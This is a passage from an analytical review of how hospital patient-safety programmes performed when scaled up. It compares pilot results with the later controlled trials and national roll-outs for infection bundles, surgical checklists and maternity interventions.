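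AHRQ attributes the remaining infections mainly to a small percentage of units with rates above 3 per 1,000. Some of those units probably had real problems, but others may have been unlucky. By the sixth quarter the average unit had 457 line days and about 0.5 infections, so two infections in a quarter would put its rate above 3. If every unit had been identical, about one in ten would have had two or more infections by chance.

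### The urinary-catheter programme

The next programme used CUSP to prevent urinary tract infections caused by bladder catheters. Staff reviewed each day whether patients still needed the catheter, used alternatives where possible, and paid more attention to sterile insertion and later care. Units could adapt these practices to their circumstances. Support included monthly calls with experts, monthly coaching calls and three meetings, some of them online.

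Saint, Greene and colleagues (2016), in *A Program to Prevent Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infection in Acute Care*, reported results for 926 units in 603 hospitals, from the first four of nine cohorts:

| Type of unit | Number | Infections per 1,000 catheter days | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Patients with a catheter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intensive care | 553 | 2.28 to 1.54 | 0.68 (0.56–0.82) | 20.1% to 18.8% |
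| ICUs | 373 | 2.48 to 2.50 | 1.01 (0.87–1.17) | 62.8% to 61.9% |

The rate fell by 32% outside intensive care but did not change in ICUs, where the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 13%. Saint and colleagues suggest that ICU staff see catheters as necessary for monitoring very sick patients' urine output. If so, staff who are asked each day whether a catheter can be removed will usually say no. They also note that ICU patients often have fevers, which lead doctors to send urine and other fluids for culture. When doctors order more cultures, more patients meet the definition of an infection, whether or not the catheter caused the fever.

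National data from the CDC show a similar split, with these infections falling by 14% outside intensive care between 2009 and 2012 and rising by 9% in ICUs. The programme's 32% reduction is larger than the national decline and took only 14 months, but Saint and colleagues can't rule out that wards outside the programme improved as much over the same period. Missing data are also a concern. The researchers had to exclude 276 of the 1,202 enrolled units, which were more often in small, rural or non-teaching hospitals. Only 573 of the remaining 926 submitted all the expected data, though their results did not differ significantly from the others'.

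Saint and colleagues call the last 12 months of the programme its "sustainability" phase. Coaching calls and meetings continued through that year, so the results were measured while the programme's support was still in place.

The ICU result is easy to miss in later summaries. AHRQ's *Comprehensive Unit-based Safety Program* describes CUSP as "a proven method" and lists a 30% reduction in urinary-catheter infections outside intensive care, but does not mention that the ICUs failed to improve. AHRQ's *Supporting Statement Part A*, written to justify a follow-on programme, does report that rates in ICUs did not fall significantly across the nine cohorts, and that some ICUs in the central-line programme did worse than others.

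### Programmes aimed at high infection rates

AHRQ's follow-on programme recruited ICUs with too many central-line or urinary-catheter infections. It measured eligibility by the cumulative attributable difference, the number of infections a unit would have to prevent to reach a set reduction goal. AHRQ's *FAQs for Interested ICUs* (2018), written for a later cohort, based eligibility on a single year of data. A typical ICU with a rate near 1 has only about two line infections a year, so a single infection can change whether it qualifies.

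*Multistate programme to reduce catheter-associated infections in intensive care units* (Meddings, Greene and colleagues, 2020) reports on the first two of six cohorts. The programme recruited 366 ICUs, and the analysis covers 274 of them. Only 146 of these had a positive score for central-line infections, because some units qualified through urinary infections alone and hospitals with eligible ICUs could enrol others too.

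The unadjusted central-line infection rate fell from 1.08 to 0.78 during the programme, or by 27%. But Meddings and colleagues had monthly data for the 13 months before the programme, so they could ask whether infections fell faster once it started. They estimated two trends:

- before the programme, a rate ratio of 0.95 (0.77–1.19), or a 5% fall;
- during the programme, a rate ratio of 0.71 (0.53–0.96), or a 29% fall.

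Dividing the second by the first gives 0.75, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.08. The trend may therefore have improved by about 25%, but the data are also compatible with no improvement. The ratio does not mean that infections were 25% lower after the programme than before. For urinary infections, the same calculation gives 0.79 (0.59–1.06).

In the 146 units with a positive score, the central-line ratio was 1.23 (0.78–1.95), so there was no sign that the programme helped the units it was meant for. The other units must have done better than average, because the overall ratio was 0.75. Struggling units may be harder to improve, or the difference could reflect regression to the mean. If that regression began before the programme, rates would already have been falling during the baseline, and the programme would have had to lower them even faster to show an effect.

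Meddings and colleagues thought that low participation may have contributed to the result, and the team changed the programme for later cohorts, putting more emphasis on CUSP and teamwork and adding templates for action plans. The final report on all six cohorts is Molefe, Hung and colleagues (2022), *AHRQ Safety Program for Intensive Care Units*. The figures from the first two cohorts do not cover the revised version, so they should not be used to judge the whole programme.

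Another national programme, the CDC-funded STRIVE (States Targeting Reduction in Infections via Engagement), ran from November 2016 to May 2018. It targeted hospitals with high rates of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection, and of at least one other hospital-acquired infection. The 387 participating hospitals got videos, webinars and access to experts. Patel, Greene and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Results of a National Intervention to Prevent Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infection*, found that central-line infections went from 0.88 to 0.80 per 1,000 line days, and concluded that the programme had not reduced them. Urinary-catheter infections changed similarly little, from 1.12 to 1.04.

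Hospitals in STRIVE also used fewer central lines, with line days falling from 24.05 to 22.07 per 100 patient days. Line infections therefore fell by about 17% per patient day, compared with 9% per line day. But line use was already declining before STRIVE began, so not all of the drop in use can be attributed to the programme either.

### Explaining the weaker later results

The four central-line programmes form a clear sequence:

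| Programme | Sites analysed | Change in mean rate | Unadjusted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone, to 16–18 months | 103 ICUs | 7.7 to 1.3 | 83% |
| National central-line programme | 1,071 ICUs | 1.96 to 1.15 | 41% |
| AHRQ programme for high-rate ICUs | 274 ICUs | 1.08 to 0.78 | 27% |
| STRIVE | 387 hospitals (ICUs and wards) | 0.88 to 0.80 | 9% |

Each programme started from a lower infection rate than the one before. The ICUs that AHRQ recruited for having too many infections started below the rate the national programme had reached by its end. Meddings and colleagues suggest that further improvement may have become difficult, but they also warn that CDC changed its definitions between 2011 and 2015. Some of the apparent progress between programmes may therefore be due to the new definitions.

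Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether sites with low starting rates can improve further. AHRQ reports that states with low rates at the start of the national programme still improved. *A National Collaborative Project to Decrease Healthcare-Associated Infections in Intensive Care Units* reports that a collaborative in 21 Portuguese hospitals cut central-line infections from 1.5 to 0.5 between 2023 and 2025. That figure covers only the teams that reported for at least 36 months, and there was no control group, but it shows that a large fall from 1.5 is possible. However, *Central-line associated bloodstream infections in intensive care units*, a later analysis of a trial of antiseptic bathing, found that chlorhexidine reduced infections in ICUs that started at 0.8 or more (rate ratio 0.61, 0.42–0.88). In ICUs that started lower, the ratio was 0.88, but the interval (0.42–1.86) is so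 wide that the benefit could have been the same in both groups.

ICUs in the urinary-catheter programme did not improve. A low starting rate can't explain this, because their rate was slightly higher than that of other units at the start. They also had the same kind of support as other units for the same length of time. Something about intensive care, or about how infections are diagnosed there, seems a more likely cause.

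Low rates make a real effect harder to detect. Given the width of the confidence interval, the result for AHRQ's programme for high-rate ICUs would have been statistically significant only if the observed ratio had been below about 0.69. If the true ratio was 0.75, a study of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting the effect. For an 80% chance, the true ratio would have had to be about 0.59. The result is therefore inconclusive and does not show that the programme failed.

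The results also differ partly because Meddings and colleagues subtracted the existing trend, while the national programme compared its results with an average for the previous year. The unadjusted reductions at about 12 months were 36% in the national programme and 27% in the high-rate programme, a much smaller difference than the contrast between a "43% reduction" and "no significant effect" suggests.

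The later programmes' short duration probably explains little. Both ran for about a year or more, and by 12 months the national programme had achieved most of its eventual reduction and Keystone's rate had roughly halved. Staff in struggling hospitals may have needed longer to change their habits, but neither study followed them long enough to test this.

Later programmes provided less support. AHRQ's programme for high-rate ICUs relied heavily on webinars and short videos, with one in-person state-wide meeting and visits to some hospitals. It had no money for supplies or staff time, whereas Keystone had required a doctor and a nurse to set time aside. Many units made little use of the training. At the start, 90% of the ICUs completed a needs assessment, but only 35% completed the follow-up, and 100 submitted action plans. Earlier programmes had asked all units to carry out one short bundle,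 while this one asked each unit to find its own gaps and plan around them, which is demanding for an understaffed ICU.

The hospitals may also have been harder to help. Site visits and coaching calls suggested that senior leaders were often not engaged and that staff had little time for the project. Meddings and colleagues suspect that mergers, new record systems and management changes also hindered the project, though they say their evidence for this is limited.

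The studies can't separate the effects of limited support from those of difficult sites, because the same programmes had both. Meddings and colleagues recommend that future programmes use randomised designs that test the method of support as well as its effect on infections. For example, a programme could randomly assign struggling ICUs to in-person coaching or to webinars alone to find out whether the extra support was worth its cost.

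## Controlled trials across many hospitals

Before Meddings and colleagues made that recommendation, two controlled studies had already tested the Michigan method, with conflicting results. In an American trial, infections fell much faster in hospitals using the programme than in hospitals waiting to start, but in an English study they fell equally fast in both groups. Large controlled evaluations of other safety programmes have often found little benefit, despite encouraging early results.

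### The Adventist trial

Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 35 hospitals in two Adventist health systems, with 45 ICUs in total, to start the line bundle and CUSP in either March or October 2007. They followed both groups until September 2008.

| Infections per 1,000 line days | March starters | October starters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2006 | 4.48 | 2.71 |
| October to December 2007 | 1.33 | 2.16 |
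| End of study (calculated from the reported reductions) | about 0.85 | about 0.84 |

In the last quarter of 2007, the adjusted infection rate in the March group was 0.19 times the rate in the October group (95% interval 0.06–0.57), so the true reduction could be anywhere from 43% to 94%. The estimated effect was smaller without adjustment. Infections fell by 70% in the March group and 20% in the October group, a ratio of 0.37. The March group also started with a higher rate, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so some of its larger fall may have been regression to the mean.

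The October group had already started its own programme in the quarter used for the comparison. This probably made little difference, since infections fell by only 7% in the first quarter of the later national programme.

The October group's later results support the main result. Its rate fell by 20% in the roughly 16 months before it started the programme, then by about 61% within a year of starting. By then no hospitals were still waiting to start, so the second fall is only a before-and-after result. But the decline sped up sharply once the programme began, as would be expected if the programme worked.

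The trial therefore answers the main objection to Keystone, that it had no control group. It does not show whether a health system can get the same effect in hundreds of units.

### Matching Michigan

Between April 2009 and March 2011, England tried to match Michigan's rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 line days. The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, invited every acute hospital with an ICU to join the program, called Matching Michigan, and all 139 chief executives agreed.

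Published counts of the units differ. Bion, Richardson, Hibbert and colleagues (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, count 223 ICUs in the study. Of these, 215 (196 adult and 19 paediatric) submitted at least some infection data, and only 147 submitted data for every month. Dixon-Woods and colleagues give the final rate as 1.48 across "215 adult ICUs", but the 215 include the paediatric units, and 1.48 is the rate for adult units only.

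The adult rate fell 60%, from 3.7 in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last. But the first figure came from 15 units in north-east England and the last from adult units across the country, so the fall does not measure the change in any fixed group of units. The paediatric rate fell from 5.65 to 2.89, but the first figure came from only four units and the decline was not statistically significant.

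The units joined in four clusters. Each cluster had a training day on counting infections, collected data for three to six months, and then had a training day on the interventions. This staggered start let the researchers look for a secular trend:

1. The first cluster started at 3.7. If nothing outside the programme was changing, later clusters should have started near 3.7 too.
2. Instead, each later cluster started close to the rate that the previous one had reached after its training. Units had improved about as much while waiting as others had inside the programme.
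3. Bion and colleagues then checked whether the decline became steeper after the second training day. It did not.
4. They also counted line infections that patients already had when they reached the ICU. The programme did not target these, but they fell in parallel, and ICU-acquired infections stayed at about the same share of the total.

Other infections were falling as well. Bloodstream infections with MRSA, a resistant bacterium, fell by 22% nationally over the same two years.

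This design has weaknesses. The clusters did not join in random order, and waiting units could read about the interventions on a public website or work harder because they knew their turn was coming. The statistical test also treats the second training day as the start of the programme, although units had been counting their infections for months by then, so any improvement prompted by counting alone would appear in the baseline. Bion and colleagues think the programme probably contributed to the national decline, although they could not separate its effect from other influences.

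The infection counts were roughly accurate. Reviewers checked the records of 177 patients with positive blood cultures in 17 units and counted 21 line infections, while the units had declared 17. Uneven testing was a bigger problem for comparing units. Some took about eight times as many blood cultures per patient day as others, and a unit that tests less will find fewer infections.

Both studies may be right, because they tested different things. The October group in the Adventist trial was waiting to start in 2007, before AHRQ's national programme. In England, the same practices had been government policy for two years, and many of the staff whom Dixon-Woods and colleagues interviewed thought they had already solved the problem. English units also got less support than Keystone's. Keystone brought all its teams together every six months for workshops of up to two days, while each English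 cluster had two training events of a day or less, and the organisers dropped the teleconferences because few people attended. The Adventist result is therefore a better guide to what the full method adds in hospitals that do not yet use these practices, and the English result is a better guide to what a lighter version adds in hospitals that mostly do.

*Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that a multidisciplinary collaboration formed in 2011, in response to Matching Michigan, to create a national system for counting the infections. The system's first six years of results cover April 2017 to March 2023.

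### The Safer Patients Initiative

The Health Foundation, a British charity, funded a broader programme that aimed to make several kinds of hospital care more reliable and to change how hospitals were run. Its first phase lasted 18 months in four hospitals, one in each country of the UK. *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (Benning and colleagues, 2011) found that staff in these hospitals became better at monitoring patients' vital signs. The evidence of wider organisational change was less convincing. According to *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, a review that covers the study, only 1 of 11 staff-survey measures changed in favour of the four hospitals compared with 18 control hospitals.

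The second phase had a smaller budget per hospital and slightly more time than the first. Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, in *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (2011), compared nine participating hospitals with nine matched controls. They had no single main outcome, but almost none of their measures differed significantly between the two groups.

For example, the use of a recommended score for the severity of pneumonia rose from 2.0% of patients to 41.7% in the participating hospitals, and from 1.9% to 21.4% in the control hospitals. A before-and-after study of the participating hospitals alone would have made the programme look like a clear success. The odds of using the score grew 2.1 times as much in the participating hospitals as in the controls, but each percentage is based on only 50 to 60 patients. The 99% interval therefore runs from 0.4 to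 11.1, so the programme may have helped considerably or not at all.

The results for hand hygiene and infections are easier to interpret. Hospitals in both groups used far more soap and alcohol rub, and their rates of MRSA and *C. difficile* infection fell by similar amounts. The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011) reports that much of the care was already good at the start. For example, more than 94% of surgical patients were getting preventive antibiotics when they should.

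Among the medical patients whose notes the researchers reviewed, mortality fell from 10.3% to 6.1% in participating hospitals and rose from 17.3% to 21.4% in control hospitals (p = 0.043). Benning and colleagues did not attribute this difference to the programme, because reviewers judged fewer than 8% of the deaths avoidable. The groups also differed before the second phase began, and with so many comparisons a few will reach p < 0.05 by chance.

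Benning and colleagues think that national policy and growing professional agreement were improving care in both groups, so the programme had little to add. They also suggest that its full effect might take longer to appear.

### Emergency abdominal surgery

Emergency laparotomy is urgent surgery to open the abdomen, for example to repair a perforated bowel, and many patients die afterwards. In the ELPQuiC project, four English hospitals introduced a short bundle of care steps for these patients, including prompt antibiotics, surgery within six hours of the decision to operate, and intensive care after surgery. The share of patients who died at these hospitals, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 15.6% before the bundle was introduced to 9.6% after.

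The EPOCH trial tested whether a national programme could achieve similar results in 93 UK hospitals. Its organisers trained senior clinicians to introduce a recommended pathway of care, using teamwork and regular data on their patients. In the trial's stepped-wedge design, 15 regional clusters of hospitals started in random order, one every five weeks.

About 16% of patients died within 90 days, whether or not their hospital had started the programme. The hazard ratio was 1.11 (95% interval 0.96–1.28), so deaths were, if anything, slightly more common under the programme. The trial included 15,873 patients, enough to rule out a reduction of more than about 4%. The risk of death had fallen by 38% in the four ELPQuiC hospitals, and chance in the larger trial cannot explain a difference that large.

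Weak uptake could explain much of it. Stephens, Peden and colleagues (2018), in *Improving care at scale*, found that the organisers had delivered the training as planned but that hospitals varied in how they used it. Of the 93 hospitals, 77 answered a questionnaire at the end, and 33 of those said they had followed the improvement method closely. The pathway had 37 processes, and more than half of the respondents had tried to improve only 11 of them. The clinicians leading the work often had little time for it and struggled to get colleagues involved.

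The comparison hospitals were also changing. A national audit of the operation had started collecting data four months before the trial began recruiting, so hospitals waiting for EPOCH were already measuring their care. The last cluster had very little time to change how surgeons, anaesthetists, emergency doctors and ICU staff work together, because it started about ten weeks before the trial stopped recruiting patients.

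*Implementation of Best Practices in Pancreatic Cancer Care in the Netherlands* contrasts EPOCH with PORSCH, another stepped-wedge trial, which nearly halved 90-day deaths among 1,805 Dutch patients who had pancreatic surgery. PORSCH gave hospitals an algorithm for recognising complications early, which is a much narrower task than improving EPOCH's 37 processes, although the patients and hospitals also differed.

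### Team training in maternity units

Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training (PROMPT) brings midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists together to rehearse emergencies. It began at Southmead Hospital in Bristol. After the hospital introduced yearly training, low Apgar scores, which indicate that a newborn is in poor condition, fell from 87 to 45 per 10,000 births. Brain injuries from lack of oxygen also halved. These results come from a before-and-after study at the hospital that developed the training, so they could be affected by both the secular trends and the selection of striking pilots discussed earlier.

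The THISTLE trial introduced PROMPT in 12 Scottish maternity units in a stepped-wedge design. Staff from each unit learned to run the course and then taught it to their colleagues. The share of term babies with a low Apgar score five minutes after birth rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% after it. In a stepped-wedge trial, most births in the trained group happen later than those in the untrained group, so an underlying rise over time could hide a benefit. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the odds ratio was 0.79 (0.63–1.01), which suggests a possible reduction but rules out a halving.

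That analysis assumed that every unit started on its assigned date, but some started early, others started late, and two never ran the training. With the actual dates, the odds ratio was 1.01 (0.84–1.22). This analysis loses some of the protection of randomisation, because units in effect chose when to start. But a unit can't benefit from training it has not held, so PROMPT probably did not cause the possible reduction in the first analysis.

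The training also varied from unit to unit. THISTLE therefore shows that this way of spreading PROMPT did not work in Scotland, but is a weaker test of whether the course as taught in Bristol prevents harm.

### OASI2 and other recent trials

Another maternity programme kept a measurable benefit when it grew from a pilot to 16 units. It aims to prevent obstetric anal sphincter injury (OASI), a severe tear during childbirth. Its bundle has four parts:

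- discussing the risk with the woman during pregnancy;
- supporting the perineum by hand during the birth;
- cutting at the correct angle if a cut is needed;
- examining every woman afterwards.

*The OASI care bundle quality improvement project* describes a three-month pilot in two units, followed by a stepped-wedge study (OASI1) that added a region every three months. Local champions led the work, with training sessions and visits from a central team. MIDIRS's *OASI Care Bundle viewed positively by two published evaluation papers* reports that severe tears fell from 3.3% to 3.0%. The *IUGA International Guidelines on Obstetric Anal Sphincter Injuries* give an odds ratio of 0.80 (0.65–0.98) after adjustment for differences between the women. The true benefit could be larger, because staff who examine every woman also find tears they would previously have missed.

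OASI2 then tested how much support new units need. ISRCTN's *OASI2* (2021), the trial's registry entry, describes three groups of ten units. The organisers randomly assigned 20 new units to either "peer support", continuing help from a nearby unit that already used the bundle, or "lean implementation", with only a manual, online training and other materials. They expected peer support to lead to greater use of the bundle and fewer severe tears. The third group were OASI1 units trying to keep using the bundle.

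This is the kind of trial Meddings and colleagues wanted, because it tests the support as well as the outcome. But every unit was supposed to use the bundle, so if tears fell in all the groups, the trial could not show that the bundle was the cause. The project team also gave units in the third group a training module and contacted their leads every month, so that group does not show what happens when support ends.

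The registry entry lists a protocol and a conference abstract on the study design, but no article comparing the two kinds of support. *A Care Bundle Aiming to Reduce the Risk of Obstetric Anal Sphincter Injury* (Jurczuk, Phillips and colleagues, 2024), a survey of women in the 29 units that took part, found that many did not remember staff supporting the perineum or doing the rectal examination. Staff may have skipped these steps, or the women may not have noticed or remembered them. Among women who did remember, the survey found no sign that the bundle had harmed their experience of birth.

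One trial tested extra support for STRIDE, a programme of supervised walks for older patients in US veterans' hospitals. All 35 hospitals got standard materials, data dashboards and peer mentoring. In 16 of them, coaches also offered individual help if the hospital missed its early targets. Over ten months, the median number of hospital stays with at least one walk was 34 in the group offered coaching and 70 in the group with standard support only. Offering more help therefore does not necessarily get more patients walking, but hospitals varied so widely, from 0 to 374 in the standard-support group alone, that the medians do not show that coaching did harm.

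Large controlled trials can also find clear benefits. APT-Sepsis, a programme to prevent and treat serious infections in pregnant women and new mothers, combined better hand hygiene with a treatment bundle. Researchers randomised 59 health facilities in Malawi and Uganda, where more than 430,000 women gave birth during the trial. Severe infection-related illness or death affected 1.4% of women in the programme facilities and 1.9% in the others (risk ratio 0.68, 0.55–0.83). The comparison facilities received guidelines but otherwise continued usual care, so the trial had a real difference in practice to measure.

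An intervention can work on average but achieve little at some sites. 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical research, reports that deaths around birth fell across 30 Tanzanian facilities that introduced a safer-births programme, but that results varied considerably between facilities.

### What a null result can mean

A programme may show no benefit at scale because it doesn't work, because sites didn't carry it out, because the comparison sites were doing the same things, or because the researchers stopped measuring outcomes too soon. Researchers usually cannot distinguish between these explanations from outcome data alone, so their other measurements matter.

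| Study | Data on what sites did | Data on comparison sites |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Michigan | Attendance at training, but no measure of compliance | Infection rates as each cluster joined |
| Safer Patients Initiative, phase 2 | Case notes, staff surveys, use of soap and hand rub | The same measures in nine control hospitals |
| EPOCH | Questionnaires from 77 hospitals and observation in six | Patient data from the national audit |
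| THISTLE | Actual start dates and differences in the training | Birth outcomes before each unit started |

The Safer Patients Initiative had the best data on whether control hospitals were making the same changes as those in the programme. Staff in both groups monitored patients better and used more hand rub over time, so national changes probably left less for the programme to improve. Matching Michigan's infection rates suggest a similar pattern, but it had no compliance data to show which practices had changed in the units waiting to start. Attendance at both training days had no clear relationship with infection rates (p = 0.77), so there is no sign that the training itself reduced infections.

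Weak uptake is the better-supported explanation for the lack of benefit in EPOCH and THISTLE. Both trials are evidence against spreading their programmes in the same way again, but they don't show that prompt surgery or rehearsing emergencies is useless.

It is harder to say how long a trial needs to run. The Adventist hospitals had a clear result within about nine months of starting, but their teams had only one short bundle to learn. Teams in EPOCH had far more to do, and those at the last hospitals to start had far less time. Longer follow-up might have helped there, though it would have done little for a hospital whose lead clinician had no time to begin the work.

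Researchers can conclude that a programme itself does not work only if they know that its sites carried it out, that the comparison sites did not, and that the estimate is precise enough to exclude a worthwhile benefit. None of these four studies meets all three conditions. EPOCH's estimate is precise enough, but uptake of the programme was too low. The Safer Patients Initiative has good data on practice, but its estimates are often too uncertain to exclude a worthwhile benefit.

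Researchers sometimes respond to poor uptake by looking only at the sites that complied best. *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?* reports a randomised trial on 33 UK hospital wards in which patients gave feedback on safety and staff met to act on it. The trial found no significant effect overall, but the wards that followed the programme most closely improved the most. The programme may work when staff follow it properly, or those wards may have been better run. Randomisation cannot settle this because the researchers could not randomise how closely wards followed the programme.

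## National roll-outs compared with earlier studies

When a government spreads a safety practice to every hospital, it seldom leaves any out for comparison. Researchers then have to compare the result with the smaller study that prompted the roll-out, and account for whatever else was changing at the time. They have done this in detail for a checklist for surgical teams and a drug that protects the brains of very premature babies. In both cases, the gain researchers could credit to the roll-out was far smaller than the gain in the earlier study.

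### The surgical checklist in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and the procedure, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had any antibiotics they need. A before-and-after study in eight hospitals around the world, published in January 2009, found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%.

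*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes how quickly health systems responded. England's National Health Service (NHS) began a national programme within weeks. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and six months later Canada's hospital accreditation body made it a required practice.

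The same researchers asked every acute hospital in Ontario when it had adopted the checklist, then compared patients' outcomes in the three months before and the three months after. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) gives the results for 101 hospitals, which performed 109,341 operations before adoption and 106,370 after it:

| Outcome (adjusted) | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
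|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Surgical complications | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90–1.03) |

The intervals rule out a fall of more than about 20% in deaths or 10% in complications. In the eight hospitals, deaths had fallen by almost half and complications by more than a third, so the Ontario study excludes a benefit of that size but not a smaller one. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and due to the checklist, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months, which would be a large benefit for such a simple intervention.

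Urbach and colleagues add that none of the 101 hospitals had a statistically significant fall in deaths. An average hospital had only about eight deaths in three months, so even if the checklist had halved its deaths, the fall would have been significant only about one time in eight. Across 101 such hospitals, though, about a dozen should have had a significant fall. The absence of any is further evidence against a halving, but it is almost no evidence for or against a reduction of 10%.

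### The case that Ontario's teams did not really use it

In the first half of 2013, nearly all of 97 large community hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, and the lowest figure was 91.6%. But these figures depend on a coordinator in each operating room, often a nurse, who decides whether the team completed the checklist. A nurse can tick every item while the surgeon is busy and nobody is listening. Most hospitals had also probably adopted the checklist well before 2013, so the figures do not show what teams did in the three months that the study measured.

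*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* is a 2019 published debate by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues. Alex Haynes, first author of the eight-hospital study, and the surgeon Atul Gawande defend the checklist. They say it is a tool for getting a team to communicate, so the way a hospital introduces it matters a great deal.

Haynes and Gawande's evidence on actual use comes from England, where the NHS required the checklist early on without helping hospitals introduce it. They report that research there found very high rates of documentation but only patchy use in any clinically meaningful sense. If Ontario was similar, the study there measured the effect of adopting a form rather than of consistently using the checklist.

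Haynes and Gawande contrast this with two places where hospitals had more help. In Scotland, the checklist was a key part of a national patient-safety programme, during which deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%. Deaths among inpatients who had no surgery did not fall in the same way, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation.

South Carolina ran a voluntary state-wide programme with coaching, team training and support from other hospitals. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed the programme, with no such change in the state's other hospitals. In surveys of operating-room staff at the hospitals that completed the programme, scores also improved by 12% for communication and 3% for coordination, and deaths fell most where these scores improved most.

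Haynes and Gawande also argue, reasonably, that the three months in the Ontario study may be too short for teams to change how they work. Their other objection, that the study included many low-risk outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery, where there are few deaths to prevent, is weaker. Suppose 1,000 inpatients have 15 deaths before the checklist and 8 after. Adding 1,000 outpatients with no deaths halves both rates, but the reduction is still 47%. Urbach and colleagues also looked separately at inpatients and emergency patients, and found no significant benefit in either group.

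### The case that the first estimate was too high

Sceptics first question the size of the original effect. Many of the checklist's items, such as confirming the patient's identity and marking the surgical site, were already required in North American hospitals, and monitoring oxygen levels had been standard there for decades. Urbach and Dimick say that no item has been shown to reduce surgical deaths on its own. Urbach and colleagues cite earlier research, led by Gawande himself, suggesting that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery.

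The eight-hospital study also had no comparison group, and deaths after surgery were falling anyway. By 2019, one randomised trial of the checklist had been published, a stepped-wedge study in two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths. Critics objected that it was not blinded and that the researchers left out patients in the checklist group whose teams had not complied.

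Leaving out such patients matters because staff do not skip checklists at random. Research in a Dutch hospital found that patients whose checklist was complete had less than half the odds of dying. It also found that staff most often skipped the checklist for high-risk patients, such as emergencies. An invented example shows how this can produce a large difference even if the checklist does nothing:

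| | Planned operations | Emergencies | All | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death | 1% | 6% | 2% | |
| Checklist completed | 720 | 80 | 800 | 12 (1.5%) |
| Checklist not completed | 80 | 120 | 200 | 8 (4.0%) |

Patients with a completed checklist die at less than half the rate of patients without one, because more of their operations were planned. A study that included all patients before the checklist was introduced, but only those with a completed checklist afterwards, would show mortality falling from 2% to 1.5%.

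Urbach and Dimick make the same objection to the South Carolina result. The programme had no overall effect on deaths across the state, and only the hospitals that completed it saw a benefit. Like the most compliant wards in the patient-feedback trial, those hospitals may simply have been better run. Haynes and Gawande do not dispute that teams able to improve are most likely to use the checklist well, but they reply that even motivated teams need tools.

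The two South Carolina findings are compatible. If the hospitals that finished the programme did a quarter of the state's surgery (a share assumed for illustration), a real 22% reduction in their deaths would lower deaths across the state by only 5.5%, which a state-wide analysis could easily miss. But the state-wide result is the better guide for a government deciding whether to offer such a programme to every hospital, because it includes the hospitals that did not finish.

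The Scottish result is harder for sceptics to explain, because the fall was national. However, the comparison with patients who did not have surgery cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes in surgery, such as safer techniques or better selection of patients. The checklist was also only one part of the Scottish programme, so it may not account for the whole 39% fall.

### How large the checklist's effect could be

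Ontario's teams would have to have recorded the checklist without using it very often for this to explain the province's smaller reduction in deaths. Suppose proper use cuts deaths by 46%, the figure Haynes and Gawande give for the eight hospitals. Deaths in Ontario fell by at most about 20%. If no teams used the checklist before adoption, they can have used it properly afterwards for at most 43% of the patients who would otherwise have died (20 ÷ 46). On the study's best estimate, a reduction of 8.5%, the share would be only 18%. Hospitals would have had to report near-universal use while most teams ignored the checklist. The English experience shows that this is possible, but it is a strong claim to make about Ontario without having watched operations there.

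If the true effect is smaller, with proper use of the checklist cutting deaths by 15%, the Ontario result is unsurprising even if most teams used it. The 2009 estimate would then be another striking first result, due partly to luck, partly to a downward trend in deaths, and perhaps partly to a real benefit in hospitals that lacked some basic precautions. This seems the most likely explanation, though the evidence does not rule out an effect near zero.

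Critics of the Ontario study mostly assumed that poor implementation explained its disappointing result, and few considered that the checklist itself might not reduce deaths. Urbach and colleagues are right to complain about this, because if critics attribute every disappointing result to poor implementation, no result could count against the checklist. Researchers can test the implementation explanation only if they measure checklist use independently of the outcome.

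Both sides want hospitals to keep using the checklist. Urbach and Dimick strongly encourage its use because they think it improves teamwork and gives nurses a larger part in the operation, but they object to the claim that it halves deaths. Both sides were also defending their own research, since Urbach led the Ontario study and Haynes co-wrote the Scottish and South Carolina studies.

### Magnesium sulfate before very preterm birth

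The second practice is giving an infusion of magnesium sulfate to women who are about to give birth before 30 weeks of pregnancy. It reduces the baby's risk of cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement, by about 30%, preventing about one case for every 37 mothers treated. The drug is cheap, and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has recommended it since 2015, but in 2017 about a third of eligible mothers in England still did not get it.

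PReCePT (Prevention of Cerebral Palsy in PreTerm labour) began in 2014 as a project in five hospitals in the west of England. Parents and staff designed leaflets, forms and training together, and each hospital released a midwife for about 90 hours to lead the work. Use of the drug rose from an average of 21% over the previous two years to 88% (72 of 82 births). With so few births, chance could have shifted the second figure by several points, but not by enough to explain the 67-point rise.

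In 2018 the NHS extended PReCePT across England, aiming for 85% use. *National PReCePT Programme*, the evaluation of its first year, covered 137 maternity units. Each unit got the training materials, help from a regional health network and funding for a midwife to spend up to 90 hours as champion. Average use rose from 70.9% in the year before a unit started to 83.1% in the year after, and the researchers attributed 6.3 percentage points of that rise to the programme.

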